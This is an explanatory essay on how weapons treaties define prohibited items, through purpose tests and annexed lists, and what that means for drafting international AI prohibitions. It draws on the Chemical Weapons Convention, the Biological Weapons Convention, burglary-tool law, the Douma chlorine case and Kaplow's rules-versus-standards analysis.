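# Purpose Tests and Lists in Weapons Treaties as Models for AI Prohibitions

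## Two ways to define what a treaty bans

A treaty that bans a weapon has to define it, and the treaties on chemical and biological weapons use two methods. Under a purpose test, whether an item is lawful depends on what its holder intends to use it for. A list names specific items, either to ban them or to attach extra duties to them. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses both methods, while the Biological Weapons Convention uses only a purpose test. Governments and campaigners who want international prohibitions on some kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) face the same choice, and they can draw on some fifty years of experience with the two conventions.

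### Burglars' tools

Ordinary criminal law contains both kinds of rule, and burglary illustrates them. In England, section 25 of the Theft Act 1968, *Going equipped for stealing, etc*, makes it an offence for a person away from home to carry "any article" for use in a burglary or theft. The section names no tool, so a crowbar or a coat hanger can qualify, while a locksmith carrying picks for work commits no offence. The prosecution has to show the purpose, but proof that somebody made or adapted the article for burglary counts as evidence that the defendant carried it for that use.

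California's law on burglary tools, Section 466 of its Penal Code, lists picklocks, crowbars, screwdrivers, master keys and a dozen or so other things. A ban based on the list alone would be very easy to apply, since a police officer would only have to compare the object with the list, but it would also criminalize every electrician who owns a screwdriver. The legislature therefore also required an intent to break in. It ended the list with "other instrument or tool", which lawyers call a catch-all because it covers things the list does not name.

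Even with a catch-all, the list has missed some tools. In 1999 San Diego police searched a man named Mark Gordon and found two small pieces of spark plug porcelain in his pocket. Thieves throw these at car windows because they shatter the glass with very little noise. An appeals court overturned Gordon's conviction for possessing burglar's tools. In *People v. Gordon*, Justice McIntyre (2001) observed that the listed tools were keys, picks and devices for prying or pulling locks, and that none of them was for breaking glass. In his reading, the list limited the catch-all to similar devices, so the clause that was supposed to fill the list's gaps did not cover spark plug chips, even though they get a thief into a car just as well.

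The legislature added spark plug chips in 2002 and bump keys in 2008. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 486* (2025) added key programming devices and signal extenders, which thieves use on cars with keyless entry. Other California judges rejected the narrow reading and interpreted the catch-all to cover any tool that the evidence shows a person possessed for burglary.

The state's Supreme Court took up this disagreement in a case about a boy who had used pliers to cut the anti-theft tag off some jeans in a store. Justice Cuéllar (2019), in *In re H.W.*, was willing to assume that the pliers were an "other instrument or tool", but still found no offence under section 466. The section requires an intent to use the tool to get into a building or vehicle, and the boy had used the pliers only on the tag. He was certainly stealing, and the English section, which covers theft as well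 as burglary, would very probably have applied to him. Drafters can choose too narrow a purpose for a purpose test, just as they can leave a tool off a list.

The more familiar problem with purpose tests is proving the purpose. Car thieves in Britain use electronic devices that jam or amplify a key fob's signal, and the Metropolitan Police estimates that these devices are involved in about 60% of vehicle theft in London. Until Parliament changed the law, owning one was not in itself a crime. *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025), a UK government factsheet on the proposed change, explains that prosecutors could charge the owner with going equipped, but then had to prove that he intended to steal. The government did not want a list of devices, because Parliament would have had to update it constantly as criminals developed new ones. A ban on every device that handles a signal would not have been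 sensible either, because some people boost a weak mobile signal with repeaters approved by the regulator, Ofcom.

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* bans electronic devices used in vehicle theft. According to the National Vehicle Crime Reduction Partnership's *New legislation strengthens action against keyless vehicle theft*, a person now commits an offence by making, possessing or supplying such a device without a legitimate purpose. This is still a purpose test, but the law presumes against the device, and the owner needs a good reason for having it. Ministers expected honest owners to give one easily. That seems plausible for signal jammers, which have very few innocent uses, but the same rule would be harsh for common tools such as screwdrivers.

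### The Geneva Protocol and the two conventions

States banned the use of chemical weapons long before they banned the weapons themselves. The Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925 forbids the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and "all analogous liquids ..." (*Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous*, 1925). It also bans bacteriological warfare. The Protocol describes the banned gases by their effect on the body instead of naming them, and the words "other" and "analogous" widen the ban.

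Such a loose description was adequate because the Protocol banned only the use of the gases, and an army that releases gas over enemy trenches is clearly using it as a weapon. States could still make and store the gases, and many governments declared on joining that they would stop observing the ban towards any enemy that broke it (Zanders, 2025, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*).

A rule that covers things nobody has yet used must distinguish weapons from ordinary products. Diplomats in the 1920s repeatedly faced this problem because several gases used in the First World War were also common industrial chemicals. Chemicals and equipment are now called dual-use if they have peaceful civilian uses but can also serve as weapons or help someone make them. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a sub-committee on chemical warfare in effect argued against a list when it concluded that the growing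 peacetime use of several war gases made it impossible to restrict the manufacture of any particular gas.

Three years later, at the arms trade conference that produced the Protocol, the American delegate, Theodore Burton, proposed a purpose test that would prohibit states from exporting gases "intended or designed for use in connection with operations of war". Burton himself warned that distinguishing gases for warfare from gases for industry would be difficult, and he wanted military experts to look at the problem. Zanders shows that the delegates objected for other reasons. They argued that an export ban would leave countries without a chemical industry defenceless against countries that had one, and that it had little value while the use of gas remained lawful. The conference settled for a ban on use, so Burton's wording was never tested.

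The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, bans more than use. Its parties undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), describes the treaty as a supplement to the Geneva Protocol in this respect. The treaty has 15 articles and no annexed list of germs or toxins. The Biological Weapons Convention Implementation Support Unit (2026), the small office that serves the treaty's meetings, counts 189 parties and calls the convention the first international treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons.

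The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993, entered into force in 1997 and now has 193 parties. Under its definition, which resembles the British rule on car-theft devices, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against gas, and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The treaty calls permitted purposes "purposes not prohibited under this Convention". An annex contains three lists, called schedules, of chemicals subject to declaration and inspection. According to the annex (OPCW, 2019), the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Chlorine, for instance, is on none of them, but it becomes a chemical weapon when somebody releases it to harm people (The Trench, *What is a chemical weapon?*). This is a combined structure, in which a purpose test defines the ban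 and annexed lists trigger further duties.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the convention. It inspects chemical plants and has overseen the destruction of declared stockpiles. Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 metric tons of chemical agents, according to *Evolution of the Norm against Chemical Weapons*, a chapter of an online course from nonproliferation-elearning.eu. In July 2023, the OPCW certified that none of it remained.

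### Substitution, relabelling and splitting

People who want to evade a ban look for weak points in its wording, and lists and purpose tests have different ones.

People usually get around a list by substitution, making or using something equivalent that the list does not name. Gordon's spark plug chips are a small example, and gas warfare is a much larger one. The states at the 1899 Hague Peace Conference feared asphyxiating gases, but they outlawed the use of projectiles designed to spread them rather than the gases themselves. In the first large chemical attack of the First World War, in 1915, the attackers released chlorine from cylinders in their own trenches, which had the same effect as gas shells without using any projectiles.

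Substitution gains an evader little under a purpose test, because a new substance held for the same prohibited purpose is just as unlawful. Evaders instead lie about the purpose, which is called relabelling. For example, a government might say that its nerve agent is for testing gas masks. The claim may even be true, since gas masks do need testing and protection against chemical weapons is a permitted purpose. Inspectors cannot observe intent, but they can check whether the type and quantity of a chemical fit the purpose claimed for it, as the types-and-quantities condition requires. Testing gas masks could explain a few grams of nerve agent, but not several tonnes.

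Splitting means dividing a thing into parts or amounts that each fall outside the rule. A binary munition keeps two chemicals apart until they react to form the toxic agent, so a state could store them in different depots and say that it holds no finished weapon in either. The drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention foresaw this and defined each component as a chemical weapon, assembled or not. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* gives the example of a toxic chemical stored separately from its delivery system. Amounts can be split wherever a rule sets a threshold. If a duty begins at one tonne, three firms with half a tonne each may escape it. A purpose test could in principle cover the three firms if they share an unlawful purpose, but somebody would still have to find and prove the connection between them.

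### The terms for AI

An AI red line is a use, capability or behaviour of AI that an agreement would forbid outright. A capability is what a system can do when somebody tries it, and a behaviour is what the system does. For example, the ability to imitate a human voice realistically is a capability. If a fraudster directs the system to imitate a particular woman in order to deceive her bank, that is a use, and the purpose is the fraudster's. If the system tells a caller that it is human without being told to, that is a behaviour.

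*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website supporting a campaign for such red lines, divides them into unacceptable uses and unacceptable behaviours. This division resembles the one between purpose tests and lists. A ban on a use, such as mass surveillance of public places, restricts how people deploy a system but not what the system can do. A ban on a behaviour works like an entry on a list, because it applies whatever the user's purpose. In one of the post's examples, an AI agent must never track the neighbours' movements, even when its owner has asked for help with home security.

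The line is less clear in the post's example about biological weapons, where the system must refuse to give detailed help to an "unauthorised" user. The word implies that some users may have the help, presumably for vaccine research or defence, so somebody has to decide who they are and on what grounds. This raises a question very similar to the one about permitted purposes, which the rule was meant to avoid.

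Defining a behaviour precisely is hard. According to the post, "autonomous self-replication", in which a system copies or improves itself without human approval, allows a fairly technical definition because it consists of identifiable actions. The post describes "power-seeking" as much harder to define. For example, a system that asks for more computing power to finish a harmless task is gaining resources, but it is not obvious that this should be banned. The post suggests either a general definition, roughly an action that leaves the system substantially more able to achieve goals in future, or a list of special cases.

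General-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and were not built for any one use, create a further difficulty. The same model may correct a student's chemistry homework and help a poisoner. Such a model is dual use to an extreme degree, and its developer, the company that runs a service on it and the user may all have different purposes.

The purpose test in the chemical and biological weapons conventions is usually called the "general purpose criterion", a term unrelated to "general-purpose AI". The treaty term refers to a general rule about purposes that covers any toxic chemical or germ, whereas general-purpose AI is a product with no particular purpose. The two senses are nearly opposite, because a test that depends on purpose is hardest to apply to a product that can be used for almost anything.

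Such models are also difficult to cover with a list. A list based on what today's systems can do may need amending as often as California's list of burglary tools, and diplomats amend treaties more slowly than legislators amend a penal code. The drafters of an AI agreement would therefore have to use both methods and decide what to name in a list and what to leave to a purpose test.

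## How the chemical weapons ban defines a weapon by its purpose

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons as toxic chemicals, their precursors (the ingredients for making them), the munitions that release them, and equipment for using those munitions, "together or separately". Empty gas shells therefore count as chemical weapons even if the state has no gas to put in them. The definition applies one test to chemicals and another to hardware, because the purpose of a gas shell, unlike that of a drum of chemicals, is usually clear from the object itself.

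### The test for a chemical

The treaty text published by the OPCW defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals "through its chemical action on life processes". Toxicologists can determine whether a substance has this property, and the answer doesn't depend on who owns it. An ordinary high-explosive shell falls outside the definition because it kills by blast and fragments.

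The definition applies regardless of a substance's origin, so it can cover toxins, which are poisons that living things produce, such as ricin from castor beans. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990), a guide to the negotiations, reports that most Western countries wanted the treaty to cover toxins, while the socialist countries thought the Biological Weapons Convention already dealt with them. In late 1989 the Soviet Union agreed to cover the most dangerous toxins.

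The definition sets no minimum level of toxicity, so it takes in a great many ordinary products, including chlorine, ammonia and most medicines at a high enough dose. Article II does not ban these products. It counts toxic chemicals and precursors as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and it limits that exception with the words "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". An official who wanted to know whether a particular stock was lawful could work through three questions:

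1. Can the chemical cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its action on life processes, or is it a precursor of a chemical that can? If not, it is not a chemical weapon.
2. Does the holder intend it for a permitted purpose? If not, it is a chemical weapon in any amount.
3. Do the type and quantity fit that purpose? If not, it is a chemical weapon, whatever the holder intends. If they do, the stock is lawful.

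Under the chemical weapons ban, a stock of a toxic chemical or precursor is a weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose.

The exception needs both conditions because each rules out cases that the other would allow. If an official buys a few litres of a common pesticide to poison a dissident, the type and quantity would suit any farm, so only the purpose makes the pesticide a weapon. A defence laboratory might claim to need several tonnes of nerve agent to test gas masks, which is a permitted purpose, but the amount is far too large for it. Even a small stock of sarin would fail on type if a state described it as a farm pesticide, because farmers do not use sarin.

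*Fundamental Provisions*, a guide to the treaty from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, describes types and quantities as an objective element that protects against abuse of the intent element. On that description, the condition is mainly a safeguard against lying. But the treaty's wording makes types and quantities a separate condition, so an accuser does not have to prove that the holder lied. On a literal reading, the laboratory with several tonnes would possess chemical weapons even if its director sincerely meant to use all of it to test gas masks. A state can easily avoid this seemingly harsh result by keeping less.

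Article II does not specify how much of a chemical is too much. The convention gives some figures elsewhere for the chemicals on its schedules, but for everything else somebody has to judge how much a given factory or laboratory reasonably needs.

### Permitted purposes

The treaty sorts permitted purposes into four groups. The largest covers industry, agriculture, research, medicine and pharmaceuticals, and the words "or other peaceful purposes" leave it open to additions. The second is protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons. The third covers military purposes that are unconnected to chemical weapons and do not rely on poisoning as a method of warfare. The fourth is law enforcement, which includes domestic riot control, though states disagree about how far it extends.

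Armies need the military exception because many of their supplies are poisonous. Rocket fuel, for example, may be highly toxic, but armies buy it to power rockets. According to Bernauer, negotiators had provisionally agreed by 1979 that the treaty should not prohibit missile fuel, torpedo fuel or the chemicals that make smoke screens.

In the 1989 negotiating text that Bernauer describes, this exception required only that military purposes be "not connected with the use of chemical weapons". That wording was circular, because whether something was a chemical weapon depended on whether its purpose was permitted, which for a military purpose depended on whether it involved a chemical weapon. An army could have argued that its gas was not a chemical weapon and that using it in battle was therefore permitted. The final text breaks the circle by also requiring that the purpose not depend on toxicity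 as a method of warfare.

The exception for protective work raised a different problem. Troops who attack with gas need masks and suits as much as their victims do, so a state preparing for chemical war could call much of the work defensive. Sweden proposed to permit protection only against "an adversary's use" of chemical weapons. It withdrew the proposal while negotiators decided whether to ban military preparations for chemical warfare, since such a ban would cover the same activity. Critics thought preparations were hard to define and almost impossible to verify. Article I of the finished treaty nevertheless forbids "any military preparations to use chemical weapons", and the treaty's protective exception does not mention an adversary.

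### Munitions, equipment and factories

A munition or device is a chemical weapon if it is "specifically designed" to cause death or other harm by releasing toxic chemicals. Equipment also counts if it is specifically designed for use directly in connection with such munitions or devices. An inspector can apply this test largely by examining the object. A shell with a compartment for liquid agent and a small charge to burst it open has few other uses, whereas the lorry that carries it could easily carry other cargo.

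India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention treats the test for munitions as another test of intent, because a munition's design reflects what its maker had in mind. The test for chemicals depends on what the present holder intends to do with them, which can change while the chemicals stay the same, whereas the test for munitions depends on an engineer's earlier design choice, which usually remains visible in the munition. No types-and-quantities condition applies to munitions, so even a single gas shell is a chemical weapon.

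Parties must destroy their chemical weapons production facilities. The definition covers any equipment designed, built or used since 1 January 1946 to fill chemical weapons or to carry out the final stage of making certain chemicals. These are the chemicals on Schedule 1, the most tightly controlled of the three lists, and any unlisted chemical that can serve as a weapon and has no permitted use above 1 tonne a year on a party's territory.

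The threshold in this clause refers to lawful use of the chemical, not the factory's output. Suppose a chemist invents a new nerve agent that no schedule lists, and the only lawful demand comes from laboratories that want a few grams for research. If a state then builds a plant that can make five tonnes a year, the plant is a chemical weapons production facility, even if the state promises to sell the product to laboratories. The clause relies on the market for the chemical, which outsiders can check more easily than a government's plans. It does not cover chlorine plants, because the lawful demand for chlorine is enormous.

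The definition exempts two kinds of smaller operation. The first is a plant that can make less than 1 tonne of the chemical a year. The second is a plant where the chemical is an unavoidable by-product of lawful work, provided it makes up no more than 3 per cent of the output and is subject to declaration and inspection. According to Bernauer, negotiators in 1989 were still considering thresholds of between 1,000 and 2,000 kilograms for the first exemption. They eventually chose the lowest figure in that range.

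### How the negotiators arrived at a purpose test

Diplomats reached this definition slowly, after failing to find any property that separated war gases from other chemicals. In 1920 Britain asked the League of Nations' military advisers about poison gas. They replied that limiting peacetime production would not restrict the use of gas in war, and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. Zanders also quotes the French delegate René Viviani, who told a League committee that year that preventing the use of gas would require stopping its manufacture, which would be even harder than stopping the manufacture of guns and ammunition.

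The arms trade conference of 1925 looked for a technical solution. Colonel Réquin, a French delegate, wanted it to define, if possible, what distinguished chemicals with no use in war from those with both warlike and peaceful uses. Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) reproduces what the experts told the conference. Professor Mayer of the Collège de France saw "very little difference" between making medicines and making war gases. Professor Zanetti, from New York, warned that factories could switch to war production "almost overnight". Farmers had begun to use some chemicals originally made only for the war.

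A list of war gases would therefore have consisted largely of industrial products. Réquin concluded that states might at best ban the export of certain gas-filled shells, but could never ban the sale of the chemicals themselves. Article II still treats hardware and chemicals differently, for much the same reason.

The 1925 conference also lacked a legal basis for a purpose test. Gas warfare was still lawful, so a government that made gas for war was preparing for a lawful act. The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol* argues that without a treaty against use, negotiators could not distinguish legitimate from prohibited uses of a chemical. The Geneva Protocol prohibited use in war, and League experts then spent several years developing the test in technical committees. The Trench (2015) finds the test's foundations in a May 1932 report by a special commission on chemical and biological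 weapons. The first complete version appeared in the draft treaty considered at the disarmament conference of 1932–34, which ended without an agreement.

States took up the subject again in the late 1960s. Bernauer describes a resolution, sponsored by Sweden, in which the UN General Assembly defined chemical weapons as substances "which might be employed because of their toxic effects on man, animals and plants". The definition was meant to cover tear gas and herbicides, both of which the United States had used on a massive scale in Indochina. The United States and two other countries voted against the resolution, and many abstained. The definition in the eventual treaty mentions only humans and animals, so it does not cover herbicides, although the preamble recognizes that other rules prohibit their use as a method of warfare.

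Japan preferred lists. Its 1974 draft treaty aimed at an eventual complete ban but let the parties begin with a partial one. In one version they would temporarily exempt named chemicals, and in another they would name the chemicals that no party could exempt. Several Western governments also favoured starting with a partial ban, because industry used some of the relevant chemicals in large quantities and inspectors might not be able to tell what they were for. Many other countries raised the familiar objection to lists, that armies would shift their work to whatever the first agreement left out. I think this was the better argument, since the chemicals most likely to escape a partial ban were those with large civilian markets.

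West Germany suggested scoring chemicals on their suitability as weapons, using an "evaluation number" that took account of toxicity and of properties such as volatility and the ability to survive an explosion. In a joint report of August 1979, the United States and the Soviet Union took a simpler approach and proposed to ban several classes of poisonous chemicals and their precursors, except those intended for permitted purposes and "of types and in quantities appropriate for these purposes". This proposal already contained the core of Article II of the treaty, which was finished thirteen years later.

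The toxicity classes took longer to settle. Scientists measured toxicity by the dose that killed half of a group of test animals, and drafts of the 1980s used such figures to separate "super-toxic lethal" chemicals from less poisonous ones. The figures were awkward to use, and negotiators noted that they might have to adjust the cutoff dose so that sulphur mustard, the mustard gas of the First World War, would fall in the top class. Some delegations also wanted a further class for "ultra-toxic" chemicals. As negotiators made progress on the annex's lists of chemicals, they had less need for numerical classes in the main definition.

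China objected in the 1980s that the draft did not give purpose enough weight. It wanted the treaty to use the term "chemical warfare agents", which would also have brought the wording closer to the Geneva Protocol, but no other delegation supported the change. The socialist countries wanted an explicit reference to binary weapons because the United States had begun producing them. American negotiators replied that the general definition already covered such weapons. Bernauer thought the purpose test would become important if the ingredients of future binary weapons were common commercial chemicals, since nobody could ban those outright.

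The Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* of 10 August 1992 contains Article II in the form that states adopted. The definition no longer includes toxicity classes. The socialist countries obtained a sentence on binary weapons, but it is part of the definition of a precursor, so it illustrates the general rule rather than replacing it. The 1989 text's "domestic law enforcement purposes" became "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes".

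### Chlorine in a waterworks and in a bomb

The finished test applies even to chemicals that no schedule lists, such as chlorine. A water utility might keep 20 tonnes of chlorine in steel cylinders and use 10 tonnes a month to disinfect a city's water. Chlorine damages the lungs and can kill, so it counts as a toxic chemical. The stock is still lawful, because water treatment is a peaceful purpose and two months' supply is a reasonable amount for it.

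Soldiers then take one cylinder, intending to drop it on a town. The chlorine is unchanged, but their intention makes it a chemical weapon even before anyone loads it into an aircraft. The roughly nineteen tonnes still at the waterworks remain lawful. If the soldiers add fins and a device to burst the cylinder on impact, the assembly probably counts as a munition "specifically designed" to cause harm through toxic chemicals. If they push the cylinder out of a helicopter unaltered, the design test is a poor fit, because the manufacturer designed it to store and transport gas. The ban still applies, because the chlorine inside is intended for a prohibited purpose.

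The types-and-quantities condition helps inspectors much less with chlorine than with nerve agents. A few cylinders are enough for an attack, and a city's waterworks may ordinarily hold far more. An inspector who visited before the theft would have found a chemical and a quantity consistent with lawful use. Evidence of an unlawful purpose is likely to come from something other than the stock, such as an order to a helicopter crew or a cylinder in a bedroom.

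### Chlorine in Syria

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack at Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people. It gave up a declared arsenal of about 1,300 tonnes. Reports of chlorine attacks began the following spring, and in April 2014 the OPCW created a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether toxic chemicals had been used as weapons. The mission, which had no mandate to name a culprit, concluded later that year with a high degree of confidence that villages in the north had been attacked with chlorine. In 2016 a joint OPCW-United Nations body attributed several such attacks to Syrian government forces. Russia vetoed the renewal of that body's mandate in November 2017.

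The best-known case came five months later, on 7 April 2018, when dozens of people died in Douma, a besieged town east of Damascus. A yellow industrial gas cylinder lay at each of two residential buildings, one on a roof terrace above a hole in the concrete and the other on a bed. OPCW investigators could not reach the buildings until about two weeks after the attack, and they never examined the bodies. They took samples from the sites, interviewed witnesses and had independent engineers study whether falling cylinders could have caused the damage. Laboratories found chlorinated compounds but no trace of nerve agents.

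In its final report, in March 2019, the Fact-Finding Mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that somebody had used a toxic chemical as a weapon. The chemical contained reactive chlorine and was probably chlorine gas. But the toxicologists the mission consulted could not tie the victims' symptoms to a specific chemical.

In June 2018, the OPCW's member states voted 82 to 24 to let it also investigate who was responsible for chemical attacks. Its new Investigation and Identification Team reported on Douma in January 2023, after examining 70 environmental and biomedical samples and 66 witness statements and commissioning models of how the gas had spread. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders, and that chlorine from one of them had killed 43 named people.

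Syria's government under Bashar al-Assad denied using chemical weapons, and Russia supported it. Both maintained that opponents of the government had staged the scene in Douma and placed the cylinders by hand. They cited a leaked assessment by an OPCW engineer, Ian Henderson, who considered manual placement more likely than a fall from an aircraft. The OPCW's director-general stood by the mission's conclusions and said Henderson had not had access to all the evidence. The identification team later investigated the staging theory and reported that it had found no concrete information to support it. Russia and Syria also rejected the team's authority, arguing that the 2018 vote had given the OPCW a power that the convention did not provide and that belonged to the UN Security Council.

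The leaked assessment is a serious reason to examine the engineering closely, but the later investigation's account is more credible because that investigation had more evidence and tested the rival explanation. Article II had already settled that a chemical from a waterworks could be a weapon, so the disagreement over Douma was about who had put the cylinders there and whether the OPCW was entitled to say so.

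## What the lists of chemicals do

Chlorine is on none of the convention's three schedules, so no company had to tell the OPCW that it was making or selling the gas in the Douma cylinders, and no inspector would have counted it on a routine visit. The gap is deliberate, because the schedules "identify chemicals for the application of verification measures", according to the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, and do not define what a chemical weapon is. For verification, governments report who makes, uses and trades the scheduled chemicals, and inspectors visit plants to check the reports.

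### Sorting chemicals by lawful use

The annex gives criteria for placing a chemical on each schedule. The criteria for Schedule 1 are a history as a chemical weapon, a high risk of being used as one, and little or no use for permitted purposes. The risk may come from the chemical's toxicity, its close resemblance to a chemical already on the schedule, or its use in the last step of making a weapon agent. Sarin, VX, mustard gas and ricin are all on Schedule 1.

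Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not produce in large commercial quantities. Most are precursors, but the list also includes BZ, an incapacitating drug. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that have served as weapons, or might, but that industry may produce in bulk. It includes phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, which armies used in the First World War.

A history of use in war counts towards both Schedule 1 and Schedule 3, so the main difference between mustard gas and phosgene is that phosgene has a large civilian market. The schedules are therefore a poor guide to which chemicals are most poisonous. They reflect the drafters' advance judgement about the purpose of each chemical as a whole. Hardly anybody has a legitimate use for sarin, so anybody who holds it needs to explain why, whereas most phosgene is used to make plastic. The criteria are only factors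 that states "shall" take into account, and no formula determines a chemical's schedule from them.

### One entry, many chemicals

The original schedules, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) keeps online, had 12, 14 and 17 entries. Those 43 entries cover far more than 43 chemicals because some describe a whole family. A family entry gives a common molecular framework and lists the chemical groups allowed at each place where members may differ. Every combination counts as listed, including those no chemist has made. An entry with two such places, allowing four groups at one and fifty at the other, would cover 200 chemicals. The well-known nerve agents sarin and soman appear in the annex only as examples of a single family.

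Broad families of chemicals also include harmless or useful products. One Schedule 2 family would have included the insecticide fonofos, so the drafters exempted it by name.

Most entries include a registry number, a kind of catalogue number for chemicals. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board has advised against using the numbers alone to identify listed chemicals. OPCW's *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019), an annotated edition for non-chemists, explains why. A laboratory can make a version of a listed molecule with a heavier form of one of its atoms. The board would treat that version as the same listed chemical, but it may have a different number or none.

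Applying the list takes some expertise. Governments use a reference book to identify the listed chemicals, and India's National Authority notes in *Handbook on Chemicals* that the book needs regular revision as states declare new chemicals in the listed families. Still, a chemist who knows a substance's structure can tell whether it is on a schedule without asking what its owner wants it for.

### Duties and thresholds

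The convention's Verification Annex attaches duties to each schedule. The amounts that trigger a declaration rise steeply as lawful use becomes more common:

| Chemical | Yearly amount that triggers a declaration |
|---|---|
| Schedule 1, made for protection against chemical weapons | Any amount |
| Schedule 1, made in an ordinary research or medical laboratory | 100 grams |
| Schedule 2, BZ | 1 kilogram |
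| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | 100 kilograms |
| Schedule 2, precursors | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes |
| Other unlisted organic chemicals, all together | 200 tonnes |

Part VI of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, also limits the quantity of Schedule 1 chemicals. A country may hold no more than 1 tonne in total at any time for permitted purposes, and may acquire no more than 1 tonne in a year. It may make them at only one small facility, except for limited amounts made elsewhere. One other site may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective work, and approved research, medical or pharmaceutical facilities may make up to 10 kilograms each.

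The rules for the single small facility cover its equipment as well as its output. No reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres, the larger vessels together may not exceed 500 litres, and the production lines may not run continuously. Inspectors can check these limits by looking at the equipment, whatever the operators say about their plans. The government must send the OPCW a detailed description of a new facility at least 180 days before it opens.

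Listing a chemical in Schedule 1 makes some uses of it unlawful. Parties may make or use these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, in types and quantities "strictly limited" to what those purposes can justify. A company that sold a Schedule 1 chemical as a pesticide would break this rule, even though agriculture is a permitted purpose under Article II and the pesticide might not be a chemical weapon.

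Such strictness can get in the way of ordinary work. Two governments must normally give 30 days' notice before one sends the other any Schedule 1 chemical. These chemicals include saxitoxin, a shellfish poison that laboratories use in tiny amounts in diagnostic tests. Paragraph 5bis, which was added to the annex, lets governments give notice at the time of transfer if they are sending 5 milligrams or less of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic purposes.

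The rules for Schedule 2, in FAS's copy of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, are looser. Factories above the declaration threshold must report how much they made, processed or consumed, and for what purposes. Routine inspections begin at ten times that threshold, so a plant that makes 5 tonnes of a Schedule 2 precursor files a report but gets no routine inspections, while a plant that makes 15 tonnes may get up to two a year. The inspectors give at least 48 hours' notice and stay for no more than 96 hours unless both sides agree to an extension. They look for undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, compare the plant's records with its declaration, and check that nobody has diverted the declared chemical to a prohibited use.

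The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, in acts.co.za's copy, requires only producers of Schedule 3 chemicals to declare their plant sites, so a factory that buys and consumes phosgene does not have to declare its site.

The last two rows of the table cover chemicals that are on no schedule, and their thresholds come from FAS's text of Part IX. The drafters included plants that make these chemicals because much of the equipment could also make weapons. The threshold is lower for chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine because many of the classic war gases contain those elements. Chlorine falls outside even this category because it is not an organic compound. The world produces more than 55 million tonnes of it a year, and The Trench argues that no inspection scheme could cope with that volume.

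Because the duties attach to the schedules, states can extend the duties to more chemicals by adding an entry. In 2019 they added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1, the first change to the lists since the convention entered into force, according to OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022). The drafters did not need to write new duties, and OPCW (2020) referred governments to the existing Schedule 1 rules.

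### Kaplow on rules and standards

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), a paper in law and economics, offers a way to explain why the convention uses both methods. It compares the costs of two kinds of law. A rule, such as a speed limit, settles in advance what people may do. A standard, such as a ban on driving dangerously, leaves a court to work out afterwards what the law required. Rules typically cost more to write because the lawmaker has to study the problem first, while standards cost more to apply because drivers, lawyers and judges have to study it again each time.

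Which form is cheaper therefore depends largely on how often the law will apply. Suppose a rule costs *W* more to write than a standard, and deciding one case costs *r* under the rule and *s* under the standard. The rule is cheaper over *n* cases if *n* × (*s* − *r*) is greater than *W*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that diplomats and chemists need 1,000 working days to agree on a new entry for a schedule. Checking a substance against the entry takes half a day, while an inquiry into its holder's purpose takes 50 days. Each use of the list therefore saves 49.5 days. By the twenty-first case, the entry has saved more time than it took to write, but it isn't worth writing for a chemical that will come up only twice in a century.

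In Kaplow's terms the schedules are rules and the purpose test is a standard, and the way the convention divides work between them largely fits his analysis. Managers at thousands of plants have to decide every year whether to file a declaration, and they can do so by comparing a product's name and tonnage with the list and the threshold. Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to follow a law when they can find out cheaply what it requires, which seems right for chemical companies that don't want to pay a treaty lawyer.

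Disputes about whether somebody has used a chemical as a weapon are much rarer and take far more effort to resolve. The OPCW reported its findings on who attacked Douma almost five years after the attack. An organization can make such an effort occasionally, but not for every plant that makes solvents.

Kaplow's comparison fits the convention less closely in other respects. He treated a rule and a standard as two ways of writing the same command, whereas the convention uses them for different commands. The schedules are mainly a guide to what governments must report, while the purpose test determines what they may not have. If a firm forgets to declare 2 tonnes of a Schedule 2 precursor, it causes its government to break a reporting duty, but the firm doesn't have a chemical weapon.

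The ban has to cover chemicals that almost never come up because a would-be poisoner can use a published list to see which chemicals to avoid. Frequency does not explain this need. Kaplow did consider rules that cover too little, but a gap in a list of nerve agents can lead to many more deaths than a gap in most regulations. A purpose test for such gaps is worth having even if states apply it only once in a generation.

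Routine inspections also involve some questions of purpose. At the smaller Schedule 1 facilities, inspectors have to verify that quantities are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose". This is an application of the types-and-quantities condition, and it is easy to carry out because the inspectors already know which purpose to check the quantity against.

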